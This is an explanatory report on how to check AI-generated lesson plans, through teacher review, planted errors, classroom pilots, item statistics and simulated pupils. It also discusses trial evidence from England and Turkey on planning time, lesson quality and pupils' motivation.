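The best-supported way to strengthen review is to have the teacher decide before seeing the AI's answer. *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice* (Yan, 2026) reports an experiment that randomly assigned 240 trainee teachers at a Chinese university to three groups. They read 12 classroom scenarios and, for each one, chose a teaching plan from four options and a reason for it from another four. Two of the groups also received recommendations labelled as AI-generated, half of which were deliberately wrong.

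In one scenario, a pupil rarely volunteered in class discussions but took notes, finished tasks and joined in other activities. The misleading advice treated the silence as a sign of low engagement and recommended calling on pupils at random. The better answer took account of the other evidence.

One group recorded their own choice before seeing the recommendation, and the other saw the recommendation along with the scenario. When the advice was wrong, 53.5% of final answers in the first group had both the right plan and the right reason, compared with 37.3% in the second. The first group copied the bad advice completely in 25.8% of cases and the second in 46.8%. When the advice was right, the two groups did about equally well (65.2% and 66.2%), though the study was too small to rule out a modest disadvantage to choosing first.

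When the advice was bad, the trainees who judged first did about as well as a third group that had no AI, so judging first seems to have protected them from the advice. But in 10.3% of the cases with bad advice, they still changed a correct answer to a wrong one.

A lesson generator could use the same order by hiding the answer key until the teacher has entered her own answers, then highlighting any differences. A teacher who gets 8 km/h for the cyclist would see that the key gives 9 and could investigate. This would take time, and it wouldn't help a teacher whose answer contains the same mistake as the key. Yan's trainees chose from set options, so we can only infer that this order would help teachers check whole lessons.

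### Separate checks for subject and teaching

A school or publisher could have a subject specialist solve the questions and check the facts, and a teacher who knows the age group review the timing, sequence and tasks. The arithmetic above supports this division, but none of these studies compares it with two general reviews.

Some programmes split the work differently. *Shiksha Copilot* (2025) describes a system for government schools in the Indian state of Karnataka, where curators review AI-generated lesson plans before teachers customise them, much as Taleemabad's experts do in Pakistan. If 100 teachers use the same lesson, a two-hour expert check takes little more than a minute per teacher. If the generator writes a new lesson for every request, the expert's time can't be shared, and the teacher who asked for the lesson is usually the only reviewer.

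### Measuring reviewers with planted errors

A developer can estimate how much its reviewers miss by adding known errors to lessons before review. Suppose it plants 20 errors and the reviewers find 12 of them, along with 30 errors that were already there. If they are equally good at finding both kinds, their catch rate is 12/20, or 60%, and the estimated number of original errors is

30 / 0.6 = 50.

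About 20 real errors would still be in the lessons. But with only 20 planted errors, the margin of error for the catch rate is about 21 percentage points, so the number of remaining errors could be much higher or lower. The estimate will also be too low if the planted errors are easier to spot than the real ones. The developer must remove every planted error before pupils use the lessons.

The engineering exercise and Yan's experiment show that known errors can reveal weaknesses in review, but not that regular tests of this kind make reviewers better. There is some evidence that warnings help people notice errors. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, 93% of participants who had been told that the AI could be wrong said afterwards that they had detected errors, compared with 81.6% of the others. But the participants weren't reviewing lessons, and those who said they had detected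 errors may not have found most of them.

Training may not be enough either. *Effectiveness of an AI-augmented teacher feedback model* cites research in which medical students identified AI errors with only 56% accuracy after training.

### Sending teachers' edits to the developer

When a teacher corrects a lesson on her own computer, the developer may never learn about the error. In *The Hidden Cost of AI in Schools*, Mishra (2025) argues that experienced teachers' repairs make AI tools look better than they are, while new teachers may not recognise what needs repairing. If the software records edits, the developer can look for patterns, such as many teachers replacing the same definition, and fix the problem for everyone.

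Oak reported better quiz questions after adding its teachers' criticisms to Aila's instructions, which is some evidence for this approach. A developer can also fine-tune the model on the edited lessons, but edits are harder to interpret than explicit criticisms. A teacher may change 9 km/h to 8 because the answer is wrong, or change the cyclist to a runner because her class likes running. Asking her to choose a reason, such as "wrong", "unclear" or "doesn't suit my class", would separate these cases but require an extra click.

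Developers can also mistake unedited lessons for correct ones. Suppose 100 of 1,000 generated lessons contain a serious error, and teachers correct 60 of them. If the developer assumes that teachers approved every lesson they used and fine-tunes on the full set, the training data will still include 40 lessons with serious errors, the ones teachers found hardest to see. A record of which questions the teachers solved would let the developer leave out the unchecked ones.

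## What can a classroom pilot detect?

In a classroom pilot, teachers try material with pupils before it is widely released. A pilot can uncover faults that a reader might miss, such as instructions that pupils misunderstand, activities that overrun and wrong answers in a quiz key. But a pilot in a few classes can't show that a generator rarely makes serious errors, or that pupils learn slightly more from its lessons than from ordinary ones.

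Developers worked out these methods for lessons written by people, and they also suit a single generated lesson. They are harder to apply to a generator, because it writes a new lesson for each request, and no one has taught that lesson before.

### How developers tested lessons before AI

In 1967 the philosopher Michael Scriven distinguished two kinds of evaluation. Formative evaluation is meant to show developers what to change while they are still working on the material. Summative evaluation comes at the end and helps buyers choose between finished products. Cahen (1971) explains in *Problems and Issues in Contemporary Evaluation* that Scriven wanted the developers' own staff to be heavily involved in formative evaluation, but wanted independent evaluators with no commitment to the product to do the summative evaluation.

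Most classroom pilots are formative. If a developer rewrites a lesson after a pilot, the results apply to the old version and can't prove that the new one works.

Publishers often skipped both kinds of pilot. P. Kenneth Komoski, who ran a non-profit institute that assessed educational products, testified to the US Congress in 1971. According to Time, he estimated that 99% of the country's teaching materials had never been systematically tested for how much pupils learned from them. He also cited publishers' data showing that they had tested fewer than 10% of the 60 best-selling textbooks before publication.

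Komoski (1974) proposed a remedy called "learner verification and revision". He wanted publishers to collect evidence directly from pupils, in enough detail to locate the weak parts of a product, and to keep doing so for as long as the product was on sale. He treated teachers' opinions as secondary evidence, which he wanted publishers to relate to what pupils did. He criticised large field tests that reported only an average gain in test scores, because an author can't work out from an average which page to rewrite.

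California wrote learner verification into law in 1972. Section 60226 of the state's Education Code still requires publishers to plan for it and to give copies of the results to any school board that asks.

The instructional designers Walter Dick and Lou Carey set out a sequence of three tryouts, which a developer could use for a generated lesson on comparing decimals:

- In a one-to-one tryout, the developer watches a single pupil work through the draft. She stops at "Put the decimals in order" because she doesn't know whether to start with the smallest or the largest.
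- In a small-group tryout, 8 to 20 pupils work through the revised draft on their own and take a test. *Design Reviews* explains that the main purpose is to check whether the earlier revisions worked.
- In a field test, teachers use the lesson in ordinary classrooms. One of them finds that handing out and collecting the number cards takes ten minutes that the plan didn't allow for.

The early tryouts need few pupils and quickly expose common faults. If an instruction confuses half of all pupils, three one-to-one tryouts have an 88% chance of including at least one confused pupil. If it confuses one pupil in ten, the chance is 27%, but a group of 15 raises it to 79%. In experiments around 1970, learners scored higher with materials that researchers had revised after tryouts than with the originals.

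### What OpenSciEd's field tests found

OpenSciEd is a free US science curriculum, written by people and tested on an unusually large scale. *Developing Research-Based Instructional Materials to Support Large-Scale Transformation of Science Teaching* (Edelson, Reiser and colleagues, 2021) describes its middle school programme. Before writing a unit, the developers surveyed typically more than 400 pupils about which topics interested them. One or two teachers tried out key activities. Then, until the pandemic, teachers in at least 45 classrooms taught each complete unit.

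These teachers reported on pace, pupils' engagement and weaknesses in the material, and sent in copies of pupils' work. Pupils answered short surveys about selected lessons. Meanwhile, outside reviewers scored the unit on the EQuIP rubric. The developers revised the unit using the classroom feedback and the reviewers' findings, and released it only if the new version scored at least 6 out of 9. BSCS Science Learning's *OpenSciEd Developers Consortium for Middle School Science* reports that the whole process takes 18 months per unit.

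Most teachers couldn't finish a unit in the class periods the guide allowed, although they ran over by less as they became familiar with the approach. Teaching a plan shows how much extra time it needs, while a reviewer might only suspect that it is too full.

The developers found another problem by questioning pupils directly. In early results, pupils of different racial backgrounds reported high levels of participation. But pupils' race predicted whether they contributed to building knowledge in class, according to a statistical analysis that combined data from 259 teachers with surveys of more than 8,000 pupils (McElhaney, Mills and colleagues, 2022, *A Summary and Synthesis of Initial OpenSciEd Research*). For some groups, the make-up of the class also made a difference. Teachers' logs of their own practice showed no significant link with the make-up of their classes, so the developers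 would probably have missed the gap if they had asked only teachers.

Teachers did notice other weaknesses, even when they liked the curriculum. In UMass Donahue Institute's *OpenSciEd in Massachusetts Middle School Field Test Focus Group and Survey Summary* (2021), 10 of 40 teachers rated the materials somewhat ineffective for assessing what pupils had learned. At most two rated them that low for any of the other six purposes in the question.

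The later high school programme reached 20,000 students in 300 classrooms. In *Organizing Development and Adaptation Studies for Relevance and Impact*, Penuel, Pazera and colleagues trace how feedback changed a chemistry unit about melting ice and rising seas. The unit was supposed to follow questions that students had asked in the first lesson, but teachers said they rarely went back to them, so the developers added three points where the class does. Teachers also reported that interest started high and then faded, and they suggested more images and clearer links to effects around the world. Among other changes, the developers added Inuit perspectives to a lesson that had consisted only of analysing data on Greenland's ice. They would have to try the revised unit with new classes to learn whether interest now lasts.

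Field tests on this scale can still make materials look better than they are. State officials chose the middle school teachers partly because they were likely to succeed with the new approach, and the programme trained them first. OpenSciEd's *Instructions for Grade 3 Student Exit Tickets* (2024) also asked teachers with several science classes to survey just one, and to avoid the first class of the day. By the second class, a teacher has already taught the lesson once. A primary teacher who generates a lesson will often teach it only once, so a pilot of generated lessons should include first attempts.

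### Piloting a generator instead of a lesson

When 45 classes try the same decimals lesson, they test the lesson that the next class will use. If each teacher instead asks a generator for a decimals lesson, the 45 classes may get 45 different lessons, and the next teacher will get one that no class has tried.

A developer can avoid this problem by generating each lesson once, having teachers review and pilot it, correcting it and storing the result for everyone to use. Komoski's method then works as it would for a textbook. But teachers can no longer request a lesson for their own class, and each change they make to a stored lesson makes it less like the version that was piloted.

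If the generator keeps writing new lessons, the lessons in a pilot are a sample of its output, and the developer can use them to estimate how often the generator makes errors. The lessons have to come from a random sample of teachers' actual requests. Sixty lessons on topics the developer picked for a demonstration would reveal little about errors in lessons for a mixed-grade class or on an obscure part of the curriculum.

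Suppose the developer draws 60 lessons at random and finds no serious error in any of them. If the true error rate is *p*, the chance of this happening is

(1 − *p*)⁶⁰.

When the error rate *p* is 5%, the chance of seeing no errors is also about 5%. By the usual statistical standard, an error rate of 5% is therefore only just compatible with the result, and lower rates are also possible. After *n* lessons without an error, the highest plausible error rate is about 3/*n*, a shortcut statisticians call the rule of three.

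| Lessons checked, with no serious error | Highest plausible error rate | Faulty lessons in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 5% | 500 |
| 300 | 1% | 100 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10 |

The generator might have a much lower rate of serious errors than this, but a sample of 60 lessons is too small to establish that. If one of the 60 has a serious error, the upper limit rises to about 8%.

The rule also assumes that the checkers find every serious error. If they find only 60% of them, as in the earlier examples of teacher review, the limit after 60 lessons with no serious errors found is 5% / 0.6, or about 8.3%, which is more than 800 faulty lessons in 10,000. The limit also applies to the whole mixture of requests. If only ten of the 60 lessons were on maths, the error rate for maths could be as high as 26%.

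Few developers could arrange for classes to try 3,000 lessons. It makes more sense to have specialists check a large random sample for errors and have classes try some of those lessons to find the faults that appear only in use.

### What pupils' answers reveal

Quiz results can provide evidence about the questions as well as the pupils. The simplest statistic is the share of pupils who answer a question correctly. A question that almost everyone gets right before the lesson can't show what the lesson taught them. If almost everyone gets a question wrong afterwards, the question may be hard, the explanation may be poor or the answer key may be wrong.

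A second statistic helps to separate these explanations. Pupils who do well on the rest of the quiz should usually do better on each question too. To check this, a developer can rank pupils by their score on the other questions and calculate

discrimination = share correct in the top third − share correct in the bottom third.

Here "discrimination" means how well a question separates stronger pupils from weaker ones, not unfair treatment. Its value should be positive for a sound question.

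Suppose the decimals quiz has ten questions, and one asks, "Which number is largest: 0.4, 0.45, 0.375 or 0.5?" The right answer is 0.5, but the generated key gives 0.375. Some pupils choose 0.375 as well, because they read the digits after the point as whole numbers and 375 is more than 5. Sixty pupils take the quiz, and their invented answers look like this:

| Answer | Bottom third | Middle third | Top third | All pupils |
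|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (right answer) | 6 | 11 | 18 | 35 |
| 0.375 (generated key) | 10 | 6 | 1 | 17 |
| 0.45 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 6 |
| 0.4 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |

With the generated key, only 17 pupils out of 60 (28%) are correct. That includes one of the 20 strongest pupils and ten of the 20 weakest, so

discrimination = 0.05 − 0.50 = −0.45.

The negative figure is a strong warning, because it means that pupils who know more about decimals are less likely to get the mark. Someone who then works out the question will find the mistake in the answer key. With the right key, 58% of pupils are correct and the discrimination is 0.90 − 0.30 = 0.60. Most of the wrong answers are 0.375, so the teacher also knows which misconception to deal with next. Cahen recommended analysing pupils' errors closely in this way, as vital feedback for developers.

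These statistics can also miss a wrong key. If the lesson taught that a decimal with more digits is larger, attentive pupils might choose 0.375 and inattentive ones might not. The wrong key would then match what the best pupils had learned, so the discrimination could be positive. Someone still has to check the lesson's content independently.

The number of pupils also matters. With 20 pupils in each third, the margin of error for the −0.45 is about 0.24, so the value is clearly below zero. In a single class of 24, with eight pupils in each third, the margin would be about 0.4, almost as large as the value itself. Small samples are a particular problem for a generator that writes a new quiz for every class, because answers to the same question can't be combined across schools. A developer could solve this by having the generator draw from a bank of fixed questions that many classes have already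 tried.

Cahen also suggested testing more questions in the same time by giving different pupils different questions. If 600 pupils each answer ten questions from a bank of 50, every question gets 120 answers.

### Differences too small for a pilot

Finding a faulty question takes dozens of pupils. Finding out whether generated lessons teach more than ordinary ones can take thousands.

Suppose the true advantage is 0.11 SD, which is close to the smaller of the two differences that Agodini and colleagues found between maths curricula. The developer compares two groups, or "arms", one using generated lessons and the other using the school's usual lessons. It wants 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the advantage if it exists, at the usual 5% significance level. If all the pupils were independent of each other, the number needed in each arm would be

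*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / 0.11² ≈ 1,300.

The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the power. Because the effect is squared, an advantage half as large would take four times as many pupils to detect.

But pupils in a class aren't independent. They share a teacher, a timetable and any fire drill that interrupts the test. The intraclass correlation measures how alike they are, as the share of the variation in scores that lies between classes and not within them. If it is 0.2 and each class has 25 pupils, the required number grows by a factor called the design effect:

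1 + (25 − 1) × 0.2 = 5.8.

Each arm now needs about 7,500 pupils, or 300 classes.

Testing pupils before the trial brings this down. Much of the difference between classes at the end was already there at the start, and a baseline test lets researchers subtract the predictable part. Suppose baseline scores predict 70% of the variation between classes and 50% of the variation within them. The factor of 5.8 is the sum of a between-class part (25 × 0.2 = 5) and a within-class part (0.8), and each part shrinks:

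5 × (1 − 0.7) + 0.8 × (1 − 0.5) = 1.9.

The trial now needs about 2,500 pupils, or 100 classes, in each arm. That is a third of the original number but still far more than most developers would recruit to test a draft.

A pilot with five classes in each arm would have 80% power only for an effect of about 0.85 SD, or about 0.5 SD with the same baseline test. These figures are slightly optimistic for so few classes. Such a pilot would probably miss an advantage of 0.11 SD or an equally large harm. It would be even less informative about small groups. If 5% of pupils had dyslexia, the ten classes would include only 12 or 13 pupils with dyslexia.

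A pilot needs fewer pupils if it compares the same pupils before and after the lessons. For OpenSciEd's high school courses, Penuel and colleagues report before-and-after scores for 57 biology students, 82 chemistry students and 22 physics students. The gains were statistically significant in biology and chemistry. This shows that students learned something during the units, but without a comparison group, it doesn't show that they would have learned less from another curriculum.

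Some effects also appear too late for a short pilot, or where nobody is measuring. Cahen gives the example of a course that raises achievement but makes pupils dislike the subject so much that they drop it later. He recommends watching lessons and collecting comments from teachers and parents, since an evaluator can't write a test for a side effect that nobody has thought of.

### Simulated pupils

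A developer can try a thousand lessons a day on a language model that simulates a pupil, and no child is harmed if the lessons are bad. But the developer also needs to know whether lessons that help the simulated pupil help real pupils.

*TeachBench* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026) used a simulated pupil to compare language models as teachers. The pupil was a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and the test was 1,089 questions in seven subjects from China's university entrance exam. The pupil first answered each question without help. A teacher model, which did not see the question, then taught the pupil the topics behind it in a conversation of up to 30 turns. Finally, the pupil answered the question again with the conversation still available.

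In maths, the best teacher raised the pupil's score by 7.63 percentage points. More than half of that gain may have nothing to do with teaching, because giving the pupil just a list of the relevant topics raised its score by 4.37 points. The quality of the teacher also made little difference, since the gain was still 6.01 points when the pupil's own model did the teaching.

The other subjects are harder to explain as learning. The table shows the percentage of correct answers with GPT-5 as the teacher.

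| Subject | No help | List of topics only | After teaching by GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | 60.5 | 64.9 | 67.6 |
| History | 77.4 | 80.3 | 82.3 |
| Politics | 78.7 | 80.8 | 82.0 |
| Biology | 78.3 | 76.5 | 77.7 |
| Geography | 80.3 | 77.8 | 77.8 |
| Physics | 71.9 | 66.7 | 68.9 |
| Chemistry | 72.2 | 67.0 | 66.5 |

The pupil did worse after teaching than before in four of the seven subjects. Li and colleagues suggest that these subjects require pupils to apply knowledge to complex situations, which the models teach less well. But most of the drop came before any teaching began. In chemistry, the list of topics alone lowered the score by about five points. Hearing what a lesson is about wouldn't normally make a teenager worse at chemistry, so the drop probably reflects how the particular model playing the pupil responds to a longer prompt.

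A developer who trusted the simulated pupil could draw the wrong conclusion about teaching children. When Li and colleagues gave GPT-5 example problems to teach with, the simulated pupil's gain in maths fell from 7.10 points to 4.06, slightly less than its gain from the list alone. They found that the teaching models had shifted to correcting mistakes on particular examples instead of explaining the general idea. This would be a poor reason to remove worked examples from children's lessons, though it may be a weakness in the teaching.

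Li and colleagues acknowledge that a simulated pupil may not reflect how people learn. Their study included no real pupils or human teachers, and it tested conversations instead of lesson plans. To find out whether the results hold for real classes, a developer could give the same 30 lessons to real classes and to a simulated pupil, then check whether the same lessons produced the largest gains in both.

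A quicker test is to plant an error. The developer adds the false rule "more digits means a larger number" to the decimals lesson. A ten-year-old might well believe the rule, but if the simulated pupil still chooses 0.5, it is relying on what it learned in its original training, and the developer can learn little about the lesson from its score.

Simulated pupils are more useful for checking a quiz before children see it. Comparing the simulated pupils' answers with the answer key can expose mistakes, as it did with the US statistics exam.

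### Consent, stopping and make-up teaching

Pupils in a pilot take a risk mostly for the benefit of later pupils, and because school is compulsory, they can't easily walk out. The school should therefore tell families beforehand which lessons the pupils will use, what data the developer will collect and how to decline. It should also ask the pupils themselves whether they want to take part, in words suited to their age. The school can easily let a pupil withhold data, but if a pupil declines the lesson, someone has to teach them something else at the same time.

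In *Instructions for Submitting Grade 3 Student Work Samples* (2025), OpenSciEd's developers told teachers that they would use pupils' work only to revise the unit and would not share it outside the development team. Pupils could also skip exit-ticket questions about themselves. Letting pupils skip these questions protects their privacy but can make differences in participation harder to detect, since the developers needed answers to such questions to discover that race predicted participation.

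The safeguards for a pilot should match its risk. A single lesson that a teacher has checked, on a topic the class will revisit, needs far fewer safeguards than a term of generated lessons before an exam. One objection to stricter rules is that teachers already try out new lessons every week, including generated ones, without asking permission. If pilots require a lot of paperwork, a developer may also skip them and release the generator untested, which exposes more pupils to the same faults with nobody recording the results.

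Teachers should review every lesson before the pilot, so that pupils aren't the first to encounter its errors. The school should also set aside time to correct any misconceptions the lessons cause. If pupils have learned that 0.375 is larger than 0.5, their teacher should tell them that the lesson was wrong, show them why on a number line, and test them on the idea again a week or so later, because a corrected worksheet alone isn't enough.

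Everyone involved should agree in advance when to stop the pilot, because a developer with a release date has a reason to explain away bad results. Alpha School reportedly recognised internally that some of its generated plans were harmful, and a pilot needs a rule for what to do after such a finding. An unsafe practical activity should end the pilot at once. For other serious errors, the rule could be to stop if at least two of the first ten lessons contain one. This rule would stop the pilot 85% of the time if 30% of the generator's lessons contained a serious error, but only 9% of the time if 5% did.

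### Repeating the pilot after a model update

Switching to a new model may change the lessons a generator writes from then on, but it does not change lessons already stored. Sixty lessons without faults are evidence about the particular model, instructions and retrieved documents that produced them. A new round of fine-tuning could improve the explanations but introduce a fault in the answer keys.

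Repeating a full field test each time the model changes isn't realistic. OpenSciEd needed 18 months for each unit, and a developer could replace the model more than once in that time. A faster method is to save the requests from the pilot, run them through the old and new versions, and have reviewers compare the lessons without knowing which version wrote them. The developer should add new requests each time, since it may have adjusted the new version to do well on the old ones. Classes can then try a sample of the new lessons, especially those that differ most from the old ones.

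The scale of the check should depend on the change. Correcting a spelling mistake in the generator's instructions may need only a quick review, while a new underlying model calls for a new random sample and another pilot. As in the first check, a small sample can miss a real difference. If an update doubled the rate of serious errors from 5% to 10%, a developer who checked 60 lessons from each version would expect to find about three errors in the old set and six in the new, a difference that chance could easily produce. The developer would need to check about 430 lessons from each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the change.

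## What have classroom trials found?

In two large trials in England, teachers who used AI spent less time planning, and reviewers who didn't know which teachers had used it found no drop in lesson quality. In a third trial in Turkey, pupils whose teachers received an AI tool found their courses less interesting and less enjoyable. Their exam results didn't change significantly on average, but fell among pupils of lower-performing teachers. The English researchers didn't test pupils or measure their motivation, so the Turkish results don't contradict theirs.

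As far as the published accounts show, none of the three tools used a fine-tuned model. Teachers in the first English trial used ordinary ChatGPT. Those in the second used Aila, which relied on prompts and retrieval when Oak described it in December 2024. The Turkish tool combined OpenAI's GPT-4o with a database of curriculum materials. Any conclusion about fine-tuned models is therefore an inference from other kinds of system.

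The Education Endowment Foundation (EEF), a charity that funds trials in English schools, commissioned both trials in England from the National Foundation for Educational Research (NFER). Researchers at the University of Pennsylvania ran the trial in Turkey.

| | ChatGPT trial | Aila trial | Turkish trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | Summer term 2024 | Autumn term 2025 | Spring 2025 |
| Teachers | 259 in 68 schools | 464 in 108 schools | 193 in 14 schools |
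| Pupils | Ages 11–13, science | Ages 7–11, all subjects | Middle and high school, several subjects |
| AI allowed in the comparison group | None | Any except Aila | Any except the new tool |
| Main measures | Planning time, quality of documents | Planning time, quality of documents | Pupils' motivation, confidence and exam results |

### Planning time

In the first trial, NFER assigned whole schools to use ChatGPT or to avoid generative AI, because colleagues who plan together might otherwise share AI-written material. The ChatGPT group received an online guide with suggested uses. Teachers kept a weekly diary of the time they spent preparing science lessons for the two year groups. They had five weeks to get used to the tool, and the main result came from the next five. In *ChatGPT in lesson preparation*, Roy, Poet and colleagues (2024) report that a typical teacher spent 56.2 minutes a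 week on this preparation in the ChatGPT group and 81.5 minutes in the other group, or 31% less time with ChatGPT.

That is a large saving for a tool that teachers used fairly little. *Teachers' use of ChatGPT in lesson preparation can save time*, by Poet and Aston, two of the researchers, reports that teachers typically used it for about a third of these lessons. If every lesson took equally long to plan, a third of them would take about 27 minutes a week, and ChatGPT would have had to eliminate nearly all of that time to save 25. More likely, teachers used it for the lessons that needed the most preparation, since many science departments already have slides for the rest. Teachers also knew which group they were in when they filled in their diaries, which may have inflated the difference.

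The Aila trial raises the same question. EEF's *AI tool reduced primary teachers' lesson planning time by a quarter* (2026) reports that teachers in the Aila group spent about two and a half hours a week on planning, and those in the other group three hours and 19 minutes. The difference is about 49 minutes, or 24%. But teachers used Aila for only about 7% of their lessons in an average week, according to EEF's project page for the trial. A teacher with 25 lessons a week would have used it for about two of them, so she would have had to save nearly half an hour on each. This is possible if she would otherwise have planned both from scratch, which is the job Oak designed Aila for. But EEF suggests that teachers used Aila so rarely partly because they seldom had to plan whole lessons from scratch.

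Some of the saving may also have come from Oak's lessons rather than the language model. NFER told the comparison group not to use Oak's website at all. The Aila group couldn't take lessons directly from the site either, but Aila can retrieve them.

The first percentage compares ChatGPT with no AI, while the second compares Aila with whatever other AI tools teachers chose. The subjects and age groups also differed, so the two percentages don't show that ChatGPT saves more time than Aila.

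Use declined over the ten weeks in both trials. In the Aila group, 81% of teachers tried the tool at least once, but fewer than one in five said afterwards that it had meaningfully changed their teaching or planning. Many preferred other AI tools. Teachers who used Aila more saved more time, but NFER didn't control how much each teacher used it, so other differences between heavy and light users could explain this.

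### How reviewers judged the lessons

NFER used a panel of teachers to assess quality, whereas Oak used a judge model. Under Roy, Aston and colleagues' study plan for the ChatGPT trial, teachers in both groups would send in materials from three lessons they taught in the last five weeks. NFER would then draw 40 lessons at random, half from each group, with no more than one from any school if enough schools took part.

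Five experienced science teachers, who didn't know which group a lesson came from, would each read 16 lessons and give up to five points for each of four criteria:

- how clear the materials were;
- how well the activities engaged pupils and checked their understanding;
- whether the lesson suited the age and ability of the class;
- the quality and accuracy of the science.

Each lesson would get two scores out of 20. NFER would average these and sort the lessons into five bands. The panel would then meet, discuss the lessons in each band, move any that seemed out of place and agree a single ranking from best to worst.

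NFER received fewer lessons than it had hoped for, so the ranking was based on what Poet and Aston call a limited sample. Roy and colleagues found no evidence that the two groups' lessons differed in quality.

### Why "no difference found" doesn't mean "equal"

The planned analysis was a Mann–Whitney test, which uses only the order of the lessons. With the planned 20 lessons in each group, there would be 20 × 20 = 400 ways to pair a ChatGPT-group lesson with one from the other group. The test counts the pairs in which the ChatGPT-group lesson ranks higher. If the groups are equally good, this count should be about 200, with a standard deviation of

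√(20 × 20 × 41 / 12) ≈ 37.

The result is statistically significant only if the count is nearly two standard deviations from 200. The ChatGPT group's lessons would have to win less than about 32% of the pairs, or more than about 68%.

If the ChatGPT group's lessons were somewhat worse, and would lose 60% of such comparisons in the long run, a panel would have only about a 20% chance of detecting the difference, even with 20 lessons from each group. The chance would reach 80% only if the lessons would lose about three-quarters of the comparisons. With fewer lessons, the chance of detecting either difference would be lower.

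Two features of the sample could also have hidden a difference. Poet and Aston point out that teachers chose which lessons to send and probably picked the ones they were happiest with. If ChatGPT sometimes produced a poor lesson, the panel was unlikely to see it. The plan also assumed that the ChatGPT group's materials would come from ChatGPT, but these teachers used it for only about a third of their lessons, and usually for one or two activities. If the panel's sample reflected that pattern, the panel was mostly comparing two sets of materials made without ChatGPT.

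Showing that two groups are about equal takes a different test from showing that they differ. Researchers first decide how much worse the new lessons could be before schools should care, then collect enough lessons to rule out anything worse than that. NFER's trial was designed to find a difference. Its registration, ISRCTN's *ChatGPT in lesson preparation* (2024), gives the hypothesis that the quality of the two groups' materials "will not be equal". Failing to confirm this does not rule out a moderate difference in either direction.

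For the Aila trial, EEF reports that the Aila group's resources were "no worse" than the comparison group's. An independent panel was again due to judge them without knowing whether a teacher had used Aila, according to EEF's announcement of the trial. It is hard to tell how strong this result is, because EEF's summary doesn't give the number of lessons or how much worse a lesson could be and still count as "no worse". EEF gives both trials a "high" security rating, but on the Aila project page it applies that rating to the time saving. The comparison teachers could also use other AI tools, so the panel may have been comparing some AI-assisted lessons with other AI-assisted lessons.

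### Why the English trials didn't test pupils

EEF originally asked for pupils' attainment to be the main outcome of the ChatGPT trial. Roy, Aston and colleagues calculated that they would need 156 schools to detect an effect of 0.2 SD on a standardised science test. But only about a third of that test would cover topics that pupils studied during the trial, which would shrink an effect of 0.2 SD to about 0.07 SD. Detecting an effect that small would take about eight times as many schools, more than 1,200, so NFER measured planning time instead.

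The researchers thought AI might help pupils by improving lessons or by freeing teachers' time for other work that benefits pupils, but they didn't test whether either happened. Of the 68 teachers who answered a survey question on engagement, 35% agreed that ChatGPT had helped them engage their pupils, 16% disagreed and the rest were neutral. Those 68 were only about half of the ChatGPT group, and a teacher's impression of a class can differ from what the pupils would say.

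EEF's chief executive, Becky Francis, said the two trials show that AI can save teachers time "without harming quality". Quality here refers to the documents. EEF cautions that saving time does not necessarily mean better planning or teaching.

### Motivation and exam results in Turkey

In *Generative AI Can Harm Teaching* (2026), Sungu, Lira and Duckworth measured effects on pupils directly. They gave some teachers in a chain of private middle and high schools an AI tool for ten weeks, while others taught as usual.

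*The Classroom AI Reality Check*, a newsletter article by publicanpolicy, reports that the researchers randomly assigned 85 subject departments, not individual teachers, because colleagues in a department often share materials. Some departments received only the tool. Others also received emails reporting how much they had used it and encouraging them to continue. The tool had ready-made options for tasks such as planning, homework, exams and correcting misconceptions, and teachers had an hour of training.

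The analysis covered 2,816 pupils. Those whose teachers had the tool rated their courses as less enjoyable, less interesting and less important. Their intrinsic motivation was 0.11 SD lower, enough to move an average pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 46th. The drop was larger when the teacher had used AI heavily before the experiment.

Average exam results did not change significantly. Sungu and colleagues also looked separately at teachers whose pupils had lower marks before the trial. The educational psychologist Kirschner, a critic of AI in teaching, reports in *Efficient ≠ Good* that these pupils' achievement fell by 0.129 SD and their confidence by 0.183 SD. Pupils of the stronger teachers showed no reliable harm and may have gained slightly. Outside examiners administered the exams, so teachers' marking standards can't explain the result.

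A survey of teachers' opinions would not have revealed the problem. Teachers' average view of whether AI helps or harms learning didn't change, although those who had used AI heavily before became more pessimistic and those who had used it less became more optimistic.

### How far to trust the Turkish results

Random assignment makes it likely that access to the tool caused the fall in motivation. The researchers can't say how, because they didn't observe lessons or analyse the materials that teachers made (Barshay, 2026, *Teachers save time with AI. Their students may pay the price*). The tool may have written dull lessons, or teachers may have prepared less thoroughly because they had a plan ready.

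Teachers in the comparison group could use other AI tools, so the trial measured the effect of receiving this particular tool, with its training, not the effect of AI compared with no AI. If many comparison teachers were already generating lessons with ChatGPT, and doing so also lowered motivation, the full effect of AI could be larger than 0.11 SD.

The researchers also didn't measure motivation at the start, so they couldn't adjust for chance differences between departments.

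The exam results are harder to interpret because many scores were bunched near the top. A pupil who already gets almost everything right has little room to improve, and a small loss of understanding may not lower her score. The bunching could make the average effect look smaller than it was. It could also partly explain why the harm appeared only among pupils of lower-performing teachers, since those pupils' scores probably had more room to change. But these pupils' confidence also fell, which the exam's upper limit can't explain.

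Teachers classed as "lower-performing" may not always have been less skilled. The researchers compared each teacher's pupils with those of colleagues in the same department, so a good teacher whose class had struggled for years could fall into the lower group. If that happened, the harm may have depended as much on the pupils' earlier attainment as on the teacher's ability.

### Could the tool, the pupils or the teachers explain the difference?

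The researchers measured different things in the English and Turkish trials, which is enough to explain why the results seem to disagree. If NFER had surveyed pupils about their motivation, it might have found the same decline, or it might have found none, because the trials also differed in several other ways.

Age is one possible explanation. The Aila trial involved children aged seven to 11, who usually spend most of the week with one teacher. The Turkish pupils were older and had different teachers for different subjects, so perhaps using a single tool made several of their courses feel alike. But pupils in the ChatGPT trial were 11 to 13, probably close in age to some of the Turkish middle school pupils, and nobody has tested the same tool with both younger and older pupils.

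The tool itself is a weaker explanation. The Turkish tool used GPT-4o, a more capable model than ChatGPT 3.5, the free version that NFER chose for its first trial (OpenAI later added limited access to GPT-4o). It also drew on official curriculum materials, much as Aila draws on Oak's lessons. The Turkish results therefore suggest that fitting a generator to the curriculum isn't enough to protect pupils' motivation.

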